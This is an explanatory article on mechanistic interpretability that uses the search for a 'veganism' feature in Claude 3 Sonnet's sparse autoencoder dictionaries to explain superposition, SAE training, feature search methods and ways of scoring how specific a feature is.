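# Finding a single feature for an abstract concept in a production language model: the case of veganism

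## What it means to find a feature for veganism

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a language model's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. One of its main tools splits those numbers into a very large set of components called features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as one particular bridge, bugs in computer code or expressions of grief. Finding a feature for a concept means picking out one of these components and showing that it tracks the concept itself, whether or not a text uses the usual words for it. Veganism is a good test case because it has a distinctive word, a large cuisine and a moral idea behind it, and a text can easily contain one of these without the others.

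Most research of this kind uses small models built for the purpose or open models whose internals anyone can download. A production model is one that a company deploys to the public. The fullest published account of this work on a production model is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet by researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

### Tokens, activations and directions

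A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. As text passes through the model's layers, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The most important activations for this method are those in the residual stream, a vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. By the middle layers, this vector reflects both the token and much of the text before it. As an invented example, the vector at "leather" in "she refuses to wear leather" will differ from the vector at the same word in "sofas in Italian leather", and part of that difference might reflect veganism.

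Looking for a concept like veganism in a single neuron, one of the model's basic computing units, mostly fails. As Anthropic explains in its public summary of the Sonnet work, the model represents each concept across many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their features simply matched individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

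The method looks for directions in the network's activation space, based on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis says that a network represents each meaningful concept as a direction in that space. If the residual stream holds thousands of numbers for each token, then each token is a point in a space with thousands of axes. The more strongly a concept is present, the further the point lies along that concept's direction, which can cut across many axes. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can hold more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

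A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions exactly at right angles, but when D is large it has room for many more that are almost at right angles. Two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 1/√D, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Anthropic has never disclosed Sonnet's size. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes a residual stream of about 12,000 numbers, the same size as in OpenAI's older model GPT-3, and a reply on the same page gives a guess of about 8,200. Even with the smaller figure, the typical overlap would be only about 0.011.

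But small overlaps add up, so superposition needs sparsity. If 300 other concepts are active at the same strength, with random directions, the interference on any one direction is about √(300/8,200), or 0.19, against a signal of 1, so the signal is still readable. With 10,000 concepts active at once, the interference would be about 1.1 and would swamp the signal. Superposition therefore works only if each token involves a tiny share of the concepts the model can represent. This seems likely for ordinary text, since few sentences concern veganism, and those that do rarely also concern unrelated topics such as memory allocation.

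Neither hypothesis is proven. Templeton and colleagues call them useful in practice but concede that researchers haven't tested them much. They also think it quite plausible that models represent some concepts in several dimensions, in which case a search for one direction would find only part of the concept.

### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, finding the features means taking a huge collection of activation vectors and recovering a set of directions such that each vector is a sum of just a few of them. This is called dictionary learning. One practical way to do it is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit is a feature, and the full set is the dictionary. The language model stays fixed while the SAE is trained.

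Templeton and colleagues first rescale the activations so that their average squared length equals D, the number of dimensions. The encoder half of the SAE then computes a strength for every feature *i*:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here **x** is the residual stream vector at one token. The dot product measures how far **x** points along the feature's encoder direction **e**, the bias *b* sets a threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Most features end up at exactly zero on any given token. The decoder half rebuilds the vector from whatever is left:

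$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + f_2 \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F \mathbf{d}_F$$

F is the number of features, **c** is a constant offset, and **d** with the subscript *i* is the vector that feature *i* contributes when it is active. When researchers speak of a feature's direction, they usually mean this decoder vector. Training adjusts all the weights so as to minimise a loss, averaged over many tokens:

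$$\text{loss} = \text{mean}\left( |\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda \left( f_1 |\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + f_F |\mathbf{d}_F| \right) \right)$$

Vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes total activity, with weight λ, which pushes the SAE to account for each vector with few features. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its decoder vector because the SAE could otherwise get the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty by making every strength tiny and every decoder vector long. Templeton and colleagues therefore treat the product of strength and decoder length as the feature's activation.

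This loss has no term for meaning, and nobody labels text as vegan or otherwise before training. Training produces numbered features, and people (or another language model) have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

### A worked example

Suppose a residual stream has three numbers and a dictionary has four features. Each feature has a direction of length 1, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every threshold is −0.1, the decoder has no offset, and λ is 0.2. The model's input is "She orders lentils because she thinks it wrong to farm animals", and at the last token the residual stream is **x** = (3.1, 1.26, 1.68). The numbers and labels are invented.

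| Feature | Label | Direction | Encoder result | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plant-based food | (1, 0, 0) | 3.1 − 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | avoiding animal products on principle | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.756 + 1.344 − 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | the word "vegan" | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 1.008 − 1.008 − 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | meat dishes | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | −2.48 + 0.756 − 0.1 | 0 |

Four directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions, and the meat feature overlaps with the other three. ReLU still sets its activation to zero because its encoder result is negative. Two features remain active, and the decoder adds their contributions: 3.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 1.2, 1.6).

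That is close to the original vector, but not exactly the same. The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty for activity is 0.2 × 5.0 = 1.0, so the loss is 1.02. Strengths of 3.1 and 2.1 would reconstruct the vector exactly, but the loss would be 0.2 × 5.2 = 1.04. Training therefore favours the slightly inaccurate reconstruction. This also happens in real SAEs, where researchers call it shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues say that it significantly harms the performance of their autoencoders because it makes them systematically underestimate how strongly a feature is active.

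The sentence about lentils doesn't contain the word "vegan", so the word feature stays at zero while the food and principle features are active. This is easy to see here because the labels were supplied in advance. The features in a real dictionary have no labels, so most of the work of finding a veganism feature is telling those candidates apart.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different sizes on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the layers of neurons, so training takes less compute. They also suspected that a large model often spreads a feature across several layers, and the residual stream at a given point adds up the outputs of all the layers before it. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find interesting abstract features there, and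 veganism is the kind of concept one would look for at that depth. They concede, however, that their method still can't properly interpret a feature that later layers help to represent.

| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Features left alive (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary is eight times the size of the middle one but has only about four times as many working features, because a larger share of its features are dead. A feature for something that comes up once in fifty million tokens would probably count as dead even if it worked correctly.

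On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is less than one in 100,000 of the features in the largest dictionary. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is respectable for such a compressed description, but it leaves up to 35% of the variance outside the dictionary. Some of what Sonnet computes about veganism could well be in that remainder, and searching the features would not find it.

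These dictionaries were very large for their time. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's earlier work had mainly used eight features per dimension. The largest Sonnet dictionary had about 2,800 features per dimension if the post's assumption of 12,000 dimensions is right, or about 4,100 if the reply's guess of 8,200 is right. The compute needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so Templeton and colleagues ran smaller experiments to learn how best to divide compute between the two. The loss fell approximately as a power law as compute increased. They acknowledge that a low loss is only a proxy for their goal of finding features that people can interpret.

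The team trained the SAEs on text resembling parts of Sonnet's pretraining data, without images or the chat-formatted dialogue on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. Web text contains many vegan recipes and arguments about veganism, but the SAEs' training data did not include the format in which a user would ask Claude for either.

These findings date from May 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet had come out that March, and Anthropic retired it in July 2025. Anthropic never released the model's weights or the complete dictionaries, so outsiders cannot give the model a sentence about veganism and see which features activate. Anthropic's researchers have moved on to newer models and other techniques. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced internal mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another production model. Anthropic now also trains Claude to translate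 its internal states into readable text.

In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a comparable dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their autoencoder kept a fixed number of the strongest features at each token instead of penalizing feature activity.

### Veganism as an ethic and as a diet

To say that a feature tracks veganism, one must first define veganism, and the everyday use of the word is a poor guide. The Vegan Society, the British charity whose founders coined the term in 1944, defines it as a philosophy and way of living whose adherents seek to exclude, "as far as is possible and practicable", all exploitation of and cruelty to animals for food, clothing or any other purpose. The society adds that veganism by extension promotes animal-free alternatives. The definition ends with diet, where veganism means doing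 without all products derived wholly or partly from animals.

A person can follow the vegan diet without following the ethic, and vice versa. A heart patient who eats only plants on a doctor's advice but wears leather shoes follows only the diet. Someone who swallows a gelatine capsule because the medicine comes in no other form has consumed an animal product, but can still count as a vegan because the ethic excludes animal products only as far as is "possible and practicable". The ethic also covers wool, silk and animal-tested cosmetics, which are not part of anyone's diet.

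A language model learns the meaning of "vegan" from how people use the word, not from the Vegan Society's definition. Most web pages containing the word are probably recipes, menus and product labels. If so, a feature that responds to plant-based food would look like a feature for veganism on casual inspection, because the food and the ethic so often appear together. Distinguishing the two requires testing the feature on the rarer texts where only the food or only the ethic appears.

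### Four readings of a candidate feature

A feature that is strongly active on a batch of texts about vegans could fit at least four descriptions.

A candidate veganism feature may respond to the word "vegan" and closely related words, whatever the writer means by them. It would then be a surface feature, one that tracks a particular word, phrase or format. It may respond to plant-based food, such as tofu, oat milk or lentil stew, with or without a moral motive. It may respond to the avoidance of animal products on principle, which is closest to the Vegan Society's definition and best fits the name "veganism feature". Or it may respond to a broader topic that includes veganism, such as animal welfare, so that text about campaigns against battery cages and puppy farms would also activate it.

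The readings make different predictions. This table shows where a feature of each kind should be active, using invented sentences that no one has run through a model.

| Sentence | Word "vegan" | Plant-based food | Avoidance on principle | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Vegan fleet left its home star at dawn." | yes | no | no | no |
| "Simmer the lentils with carrots and olive oil." | no | yes | no | no |
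| "He gave away his wool coats, because sheep aren't ours to use." | no | no | yes | yes |
| "The new rules give laying hens bigger cages." | no | no | no | yes |

The sentence about wool coats is the most useful for ruling out the word and the food, but it cannot distinguish principled avoidance from general concern for animal welfare. That requires the example of the hens, whose owners plan to keep selling eggs. Other readings are possible besides these four. A feature could respond to dietary restrictions of every kind, activating on kosher and gluten-free menus as well as vegan ones, or to ethical shopping, including fair-trade coffee.

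Sonnet's dictionaries contain distinctions as fine as these, at least for other subjects. In the smallest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues list one feature for the word "vulnerability" in discussions of computer security and another for the idea, which is active on insecure code and even on pictures of people bypassing security measures. Moral and political stances don't seem too abstract for the method either. The paper's appendix includes features labeled "Criticism of left-wing politics / Democrats" and "Discussion of how AI must not harm humans". Claude models wrote most of the labels in that appendix, so a label is a hypothesis about a feature and needs checking.

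A veganism feature in the full sense should also be active on text about veganism whether the text supports or opposes it. A butcher's rant about people who think it wrong to eat lamb and a pamphlet in favour of veganism are equally about avoiding animal products on principle. If a feature were active only on the pamphlet, "pro-vegan advocacy" would describe it better.

For the same reason, finding the feature would not directly show whether the model leans towards veganism. In discussing their deception features, Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model needs some way to represent veganism to follow an argument about it, whether or not it leans towards veganism.

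### The published record on veganism

There appears to be no published report of a veganism feature in a production model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* doesn't mention veganism in its main text or in its long appendix of features, which covers bias, weapons, deception and other safety topics. Its closest related result is a count of how many fruits and vegetables have their own features. Somebody at Anthropic may have described a veganism feature in a talk or an interview, but a passing remark would be weak evidence without supporting data.

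That the paper doesn't mention a veganism feature is weak evidence that Sonnet lacked one. It describes perhaps a couple of hundred features, chosen for other reasons, out of some 12 million live ones in the largest dictionary alone. Anthropic's public feature browser doesn't help much. According to a comment under *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, another LessWrong post, the browser shows 1,000 randomly selected features from each dictionary, which is about one in 34,000 for the largest.

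There is some reason to expect that some kind of feature for veganism existed. Templeton and colleagues looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that in each category a dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept when the concept's frequency in the training text reached roughly one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary that threshold is about one in 12 million, and the word "vegan" is almost certainly more common than that on the web.

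But this test covered things that a single unambiguous word can name, such as a radish or a chemical element. It supports a guess that Sonnet's dictionary had a feature for the word "vegan", and perhaps one for vegan food. It is much weaker evidence of a feature for the ethic, which people express in so many different words that a text search can't measure how often it appears. Open models are easier to examine, and some of them have vegan-related features.

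## Searching millions of features for the right one

A person who spent ten seconds on each of the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Sonnet dictionary would need almost four years of nonstop work. Templeton and colleagues therefore used a few simple search methods, along with machine-written labels that let them see at a glance what each feature probably responds to. They found that the labels made every method much more effective.

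A text search of the labels for "vegan" would miss a feature labelled, say, "refusal to use animals". It would also favour features for the word itself, since their labels are the most likely to contain it.

### Starting from one prompt

The team's main method was to write a prompt about the concept, run it through the model and list the features most active at a particular token. Because fewer than 300 features are active on an average token, a single prompt cuts the search from 12 million features to a few hundred. On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features responded to:

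1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. the word "bridge" in several languages, including Russian
3. words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke"
5. the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

A single word activates separate features for the bridge itself, the word "bridge", the whole phrase, and landmarks in general. All of them fit the input. The feature for the bridge itself ranks first here, but its rank doesn't identify it, because a feature's activation measures how much it contributes to the reconstruction at that token. In another sentence, the feature for the word "bridge" could easily contribute more.

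Veganism would probably cause the same difficulty. To take an invented example, the last word of "My sister is a vegan" might activate features for the word itself, vegan food, the ethic and groups that people belong to. This prompt alone would not be enough to tell these features apart, because the sentence fits all four.

The choice of token also matters. Templeton and colleagues usually looked at the last token of a prompt. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. But the last token may be a full stop or a minor word, and a feature that was active at "leather" in the middle of the prompt may no longer be active by the end.

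### Filtering with positive and negative prompts

On many prompts, the most active features concern syntax, punctuation or particular words, so Templeton and colleagues ran several prompts about the concept and kept only the features active on all of them. They often added negative prompts, which lack the concept but share other details with the positive ones, and dropped any feature active on those. They mostly used a handful of prompts, and for some features one or two of each kind were enough.

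A rough calculation suggests why so few prompts can be enough. If every live feature were equally likely to be active, two unrelated prompts would share an average of about 300 × 300 / 12,000,000 = 0.0075 features, so they would almost never share even one. Real prompts share more because features for punctuation and common grammar recur everywhere. The features active on both positive prompts therefore mostly reflect something the prompts have in common, either in form or in meaning. The negative prompts are meant to remove the features that reflect form.

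Filtering with a negative example was especially important for images, because the same features were often strongly active whatever the picture showed. The team used a picture of Taylor Swift as the negative for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After filtering, the bridge feature ranked first, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

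A good negative example resembles the positive examples in everything except the concept. To find features that are active when someone asks Sonnet about itself, the team removed those that were also active on a similarly worded question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, consciousness and ghosts. Without the weather question, the list would presumably have included features for questions in general.

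In some searches, Claude models wrote the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. This produces varied prompts quickly, but prompts from one model may share stock phrases, and a feature that responds only to such a phrase would pass every positive filter.

Adding positive prompts also makes the search more likely to eliminate the right feature. A veganism feature that is active on 80% of texts about veganism would have a 33% chance of being active on all of five independent positive prompts, and an 11% chance with ten. A researcher with many prompts would do better to keep features that are active on most of them.

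### An illustrative search for veganism

The prompts and results in this search are invented. Each positive prompt gives a moral reason for avoiding an animal product. None uses the word "vegan", so the search should exclude any feature that responds only to that word.

Three positive prompts might be:

- "Ana won't wear silk, because she thinks the moths' lives are their own."
- "Tom gave up milk and eggs once he decided that cows and hens aren't ours to use."
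- "The beekeeper mocks neighbours who refuse honey because it belongs to the bees."

The beekeeper is there so that a feature for praise of veganism fails the filter. The negative prompts cover vegetarianism, allergies and ordinary cooking:

- "Maria thinks it wrong to kill animals for meat, but she still eats cheese and wears wool."
- "Ben avoids gluten and nuts, because both bring him out in a rash."
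- "Whisk the eggs with milk and honey, then fry the batter in butter."

The allergy prompt is needed because menus and packaging often list vegan food beside other special diets. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary includes "All meals are vegan and gluten-free" among its examples for the adjective "vegan."

| Invented candidate | Active on the positives | Negatives that remove it |
|---|---|---|
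| the word "vegan" | none | none needed |
| vegan food | milk and eggs only | none needed |
| the end of an English sentence | all three | all three |
| mentions of animal products | all three | vegetarian, recipe |
| going without a product for any reason | all three | vegetarian, allergy |
| moral concern about using animals | all three | vegetarian |
| avoiding animal products on principle | all three | none |

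The positive prompts alone rule out the first two candidates. Open models have features of roughly this kind. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features of open models, lists one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, labeled "references to vegan food items". If that label is accurate, the silk prompt should rule out the feature.

The vegetarian prompt removes every candidate in the table that the allergy and recipe prompts remove, but it is also the most likely to remove the target. Maria, its subject, refuses one animal product on principle, so a real veganism feature might well be weakly active on that prompt. Neuronpedia lists a feature in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B labelled "terms related to veganism and vegetarianism". If a dictionary had only a combined feature like that one, this search would find nothing.

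An empty result could therefore mean that the dictionary has no feature for veganism, or that it has one broader than the prompts allow. Repeating the search without the vegetarian prompt would help distinguish these cases, with only the other two negative prompts filtering the results. A feature that reappeared would still be a candidate, but probably for something broader than veganism, such as objections to using animals.

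### Looking at a feature's neighbours

Once a search has turned up a promising feature, its direction can lead to others. Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the decoder vectors of two features and ignores their lengths:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{|\mathbf{d}_i| |\mathbf{d}_j|}$$

Two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the worked example's invented dictionary of four features, the feature for avoiding animal products on principle has a similarity of 0.36 with the feature for meat dishes and 0 with those for plant-based food and the word "vegan", so its nearest neighbour is the meat feature. An example with only three dimensions can't be very realistic, but it shows that a near neighbour can represent a related subject rather than another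 version of the same concept.

In the real dictionaries, features for more closely related concepts were generally closer together. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two sites in San Francisco, were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and features for tourist regions such as the Isle of Skye were further still. The same pattern held for inner conflict, a more abstract subject. One part of its neighbourhood concerned balancing trade-offs, another concerned opposing principles and legal conflict, and a more distant part concerned guilt and reluctance.

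Most features near one for immunology concerned diseases, vaccines and the immune system, but a separate cluster at the edge of this neighbourhood concerned legal and social immunity. That cluster may lie nearby because it shares the idea of protection or because English uses the same word for both, and distance alone can't show which. Features near a veganism candidate might likewise share its ethics, its food or only its vocabulary.

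Neighbour search is best for listing other candidates to test. If the first candidate is a feature for vegan food, a feature for the ethic might be close by, perhaps among features for animal welfare. But the search needs a first candidate to start from, and it will always find a nearest feature, even if nothing in the dictionary represents the ethic.

### Fitting a classifier to feature activity

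With enough labelled examples, a researcher can let a statistical fit choose the candidates. Templeton and colleagues did this once, with a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code. They fitted a linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight, multiplies each feature's activity by its weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_F f_F$$

A high score predicts vulnerable code, so the activity of a feature with a large positive weight helps distinguish vulnerable code from secure code. This search found the smallest dictionary's feature for insecure code.

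A classifier can use weak or inconsistent differences that a strict filter would discard. But it will use any difference between the two groups of texts. If the vegan examples came from personal blogs and the others from news reports, a feature for first-person writing could get a large weight. The number of features makes this worse. With a million weights and a small dataset, many combinations will separate the examples perfectly, and we can't tell from the fit which ones depend on the concept.

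Later evaluations of open models use a simpler version of the idea. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that one large benchmark picks the single feature that best predicts the concept's presence and uses it to steer the model. Some feature will always be the best predictor, even if none in the dictionary is good, so the selection alone is not evidence that the concept has a feature.

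Peng and colleagues also argue that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering concepts nobody thought to name than at acting on concepts chosen in advance, though they note that results for the latter are improving. A search for veganism is the harder case by their account, because it starts from a named concept.

Researchers are still working on more efficient and reliable searches. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, describes one for the image generator SDXL. It uses outlines of objects in pictures to label activations as belonging to a concept or not, and ranks the features. A binary search then finds the smallest set of features on which a linear classifier still separates the two groups well enough. The result can be several features, which seems more realistic than a single one for a concept like veganism. But text has no close equivalent to these outlines. In an essay against keeping hens,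 for example, it is hard to say which tokens belong to veganism.

### Testing whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept

These searches look for one concept at a time. Templeton and colleagues ran the same test on whole families of concepts to find out how much of a subject a dictionary covers. They gave the model a prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features at the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to. A human judge read the explanations and decided whether any of them specifically identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

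The judge's standard was fairly strict. For example, the explanation "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while "mentions of mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest had clear gaps. Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Sonnet plainly had information about the others, but the dictionary didn't give them features of their own.

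A dictionary with no single feature for a concept can still represent it, because several broader features can identify it together. In the paper's example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. Similarly, a dictionary might represent veganism through one feature for animal products and another for moral refusal. Any search for a single veganism feature would then fail, even though the dictionary captured the idea.

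The test can also miss a feature that exists, because the right one might rank sixth or Sonnet might explain it badly. For veganism, a false pass seems the greater risk. The obvious prompt would contain the word "vegan", and the judge would probably accept a feature with the explanation "mentions of vegan-related terms". That would show that the dictionary has a feature related to veganism, but not whether the feature tracks the ethic, the food or the word.

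### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each category and found that a concept probably has its own feature once its frequency reaches about one over the number of live features. In all three dictionaries, the chance of having a feature passed 50% slightly below that frequency. The chance rises along an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic frequency scale, so a concept far above the threshold almost certainly has a feature.

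Covering a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore require a dictionary with about a billion live features, roughly 80 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary has. The team also suggest that the amount of training data would have to grow in proportion.

A rough frequency for "vegan" is available from GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia lists a feature in that model with the label "mentions of vegan-related terms and products", which is active on 0.010% of tokens, or 100 per million. Another, labelled "vegan-related terms and concepts", is active on 0.019% of tokens, according to the same site. These are measures of feature activity, not word counts. The features may be active on neighbouring words or on "vegetarian", and the text is not Anthropic's. The lower figure will do as a stand-in:

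| Live features | Approximate threshold (per million tokens) | Stand-in for "vegan" compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 | 100 times higher |
| 2.7 million | 0.37 | 270 times higher |
| 12 million | 0.083 | 1,200 times higher |

Even if only one in ten of those active tokens were the word itself, "vegan" would still be ten times above the threshold for the smallest dictionary, so all three Sonnet dictionaries very probably had a feature for the word or something close to it.

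The date of the text affects the estimate. Wrenn (2022) found 41,175 results for "vegan" in UK newspapers from 2020, compared with about 400 in the earlier study she was replicating. Some of that hundredfold rise may come from differences in what the two searches covered, but a dictionary trained on older text would have had fewer examples to learn from.

Counting words is a crude way to measure even how often a word is used. Templeton and colleagues searched for each name with a space on either side. For "vegan", this would miss "vegans", "veganism" and every "vegan" followed by a comma or full stop. The search can also count a different word with the same spelling, as happened with the element lead and the common verb "lead".

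A longer list of words would help a little. *New words added to the vocabulary of eating green*, an article about the Collins English Dictionary, mentions "plant-based", "Veganuary" and "aquafaba", the chickpea cooking water that vegans use in place of egg white. But most of this vocabulary is about food, so adding it would improve the estimate for vegan food much more than for the ethic, and no list of words would detect Ana's objection to silk.

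Based on the stand-in figure, the ethic would reach the threshold for the smallest dictionary if there were one passage about it for every 100 uses of "vegan", and for the largest if there were one for every 1,200. Both seem likely, given how much people argue about veganism online. But Templeton and colleagues tested the rule only on things with a single clear name, so the ethic may need to be much more common than that to get its own feature.

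## Evidence from the text that activates a feature

A search leaves the researcher with a handful of candidate features, and the next step is to read the text that activates each one. To collect this text, the researcher runs the model and its sparse autoencoder over a large body of text and records the feature's activation at every token. A display then shows the passages around the active tokens, coloured by activation strength. Templeton and colleagues use white for no activation and orange for the strongest. Google DeepMind (2025) uses shades of blue in its announcement of Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its open Gemma 3 models. In its display for a feature about online scams, the coloured words include "discounted", "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding".

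The token a feature activates on matters as much as the subject of the passage. Suppose a candidate feature is active in twenty essays against keeping hens. If it always activates on the word "vegan", it may track only that word, which is common in such essays. If it activates on "hens" in "hens aren't ours to use", that explanation looks much weaker.

### Strong, middling and weak activations

The quickest way to interpret a feature is to look at the passages where it is most active. Templeton and colleagues take most of their printed examples from the top 20 for each feature, though their online browser also offers a larger random sample. Twenty examples can be a small part of a feature's activity. Neuronpedia's display for GPT-2 small draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature active on 0.010% of those tokens is active about 315 times, so the top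 20 make up about 6% of the total, and that share shrinks as the amount of text grows.

The other 94% can look different. Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature is most strongly active almost only on references to the bridge, but it is also weakly active on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure is active on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, and weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts.

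Reading only the text that activates a feature most strongly could mislead. Suppose a veganism feature is active on 300 tokens. The strongest 20 come from essays about why animals aren't ours to use, the next 100 from vegan recipes and menus, and the remaining 180 from allergy advice and kosher cookery. Someone who read only the top 20 would conclude that the feature tracks vegan ethics, when a better description would be "restricted diets, especially vegan ones". A reader could also miss the ethics, because the web has so many vegan recipes that they could fill the top 20 of a feature that is also active, a little less strongly, on every moral argument about wool and honey.

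A random sample doesn't fully solve this, because weak activations are usually far more common than strong ones, so the sample would contain few strong ones. It is safer to divide the active tokens into bands by strength and read some from each band, along with passages where the feature is inactive. Web text also contains many near-copies, so the reader should check that the examples aren't all versions of the same text, such as a product page.

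### Scoring specificity

Reading examples gives an impression of a feature's specificity, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, but measuring specificity is harder. For a feature that responds to Arabic script or DNA sequences, a program can check whether each token that activates it belongs to the right set. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Anthropic study of a very small one-layer model, relied on features like these. No program can check in the same way whether a passage is about veganism.

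For Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues gave another language model, Claude 3 Opus, a description of the feature and passages with the active text highlighted, and had it rate each passage from 0 to 3. The examples in this table are invented. They assume the description "avoiding animal products on principle", and the active word is in bold.

| Score | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The feature cleanly identifies the active text | "She won't wear wool, because **sheep** aren't ours to use." |
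| 2 | It relates only loosely to the active text, or relates to text nearby | "The café's **vegan** brownies had sold out by noon." |
| 1 | It relates to the passage, but only vaguely or far from the active text | "Paul gave up dairy for the cows' sake. On Sunday he fixed the **brakes** on his van." |
| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole passage | "The **committee** meets on Tuesdays." |

Opus rated roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, but weaker ones were less specific, as in the one-layer model.

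Templeton and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The strength of a feature may represent Sonnet's confidence that the concept is present. A feature may also be strongest on central examples and weaker on related ideas, which would fit the bridge feature's weak activity on other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder's design may not separate features cleanly. Interference between directions that aren't quite at right angles could also contribute. Finally, the description of the feature may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths.

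The rubric can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters for veganism. Weak activity on a kosher menu might be interference, which a researcher could ignore. It might equally show that the feature is about restricted diets and responds most strongly to vegan text.

The team isn't very worried about low scores for weak activations. They expect very weak activations to mean little, and they observed that rounding them down to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. They also note that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This reasoning seems fair for the Golden Gate Bridge, where clear references to the bridge are the central case and also activate the feature most strongly. It is less reassuring for veganism, because the most informative passages, such as the one about refusing to wear wool, could easily produce only moderate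 activation.

The four features are also an easy test, because Templeton and colleagues chose features with straightforward interpretations so that Opus could rate them reliably. They don't present these four as typical.

Another weakness is that the rubric gives high scores to broad descriptions. "Text about food" would earn a 3 on nearly every activation of a vegan food feature. Scoring several descriptions on the same sample is a sensible precaution. If "the word 'vegan'" averaged 2.9 and "avoiding animal products on principle" averaged 1.8, the first would be the better description, even though 1.8 might seem acceptable by itself. The sample also contains only passages where the feature is active, so even a perfect score would not show how often the feature fails to activate on text about veganism.

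### Descriptions written and tested by a language model

Machine-written labels come from a procedure called automated interpretability. A language model reads passages marked with a feature's activations and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then uses this description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. The description's score depends on how well the predictions match the real activations.

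Templeton and colleagues took this procedure from Bricken and colleagues and used Claude 3 Opus for both steps. They compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the features were significantly more interpretable on average. Randomly chosen features also scored significantly higher on the 0 to 3 rubric than neurons from the previous layer. The researchers looked through 50 features and 50 neurons themselves and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

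The features were chosen at random, so this result doesn't depend on anyone picking favorable examples, unlike the result for the bridge and the three other features. It is good evidence that the dictionary's features are, on average, easier to interpret than the model's neurons, but it gives little support to the label on any one feature.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, explains that a feature's description can be too broad or too narrow. In its example, a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers all the activating text, but low precision because it also covers text where the feature is inactive. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision, but low recall because it misses "stop" after "won't".

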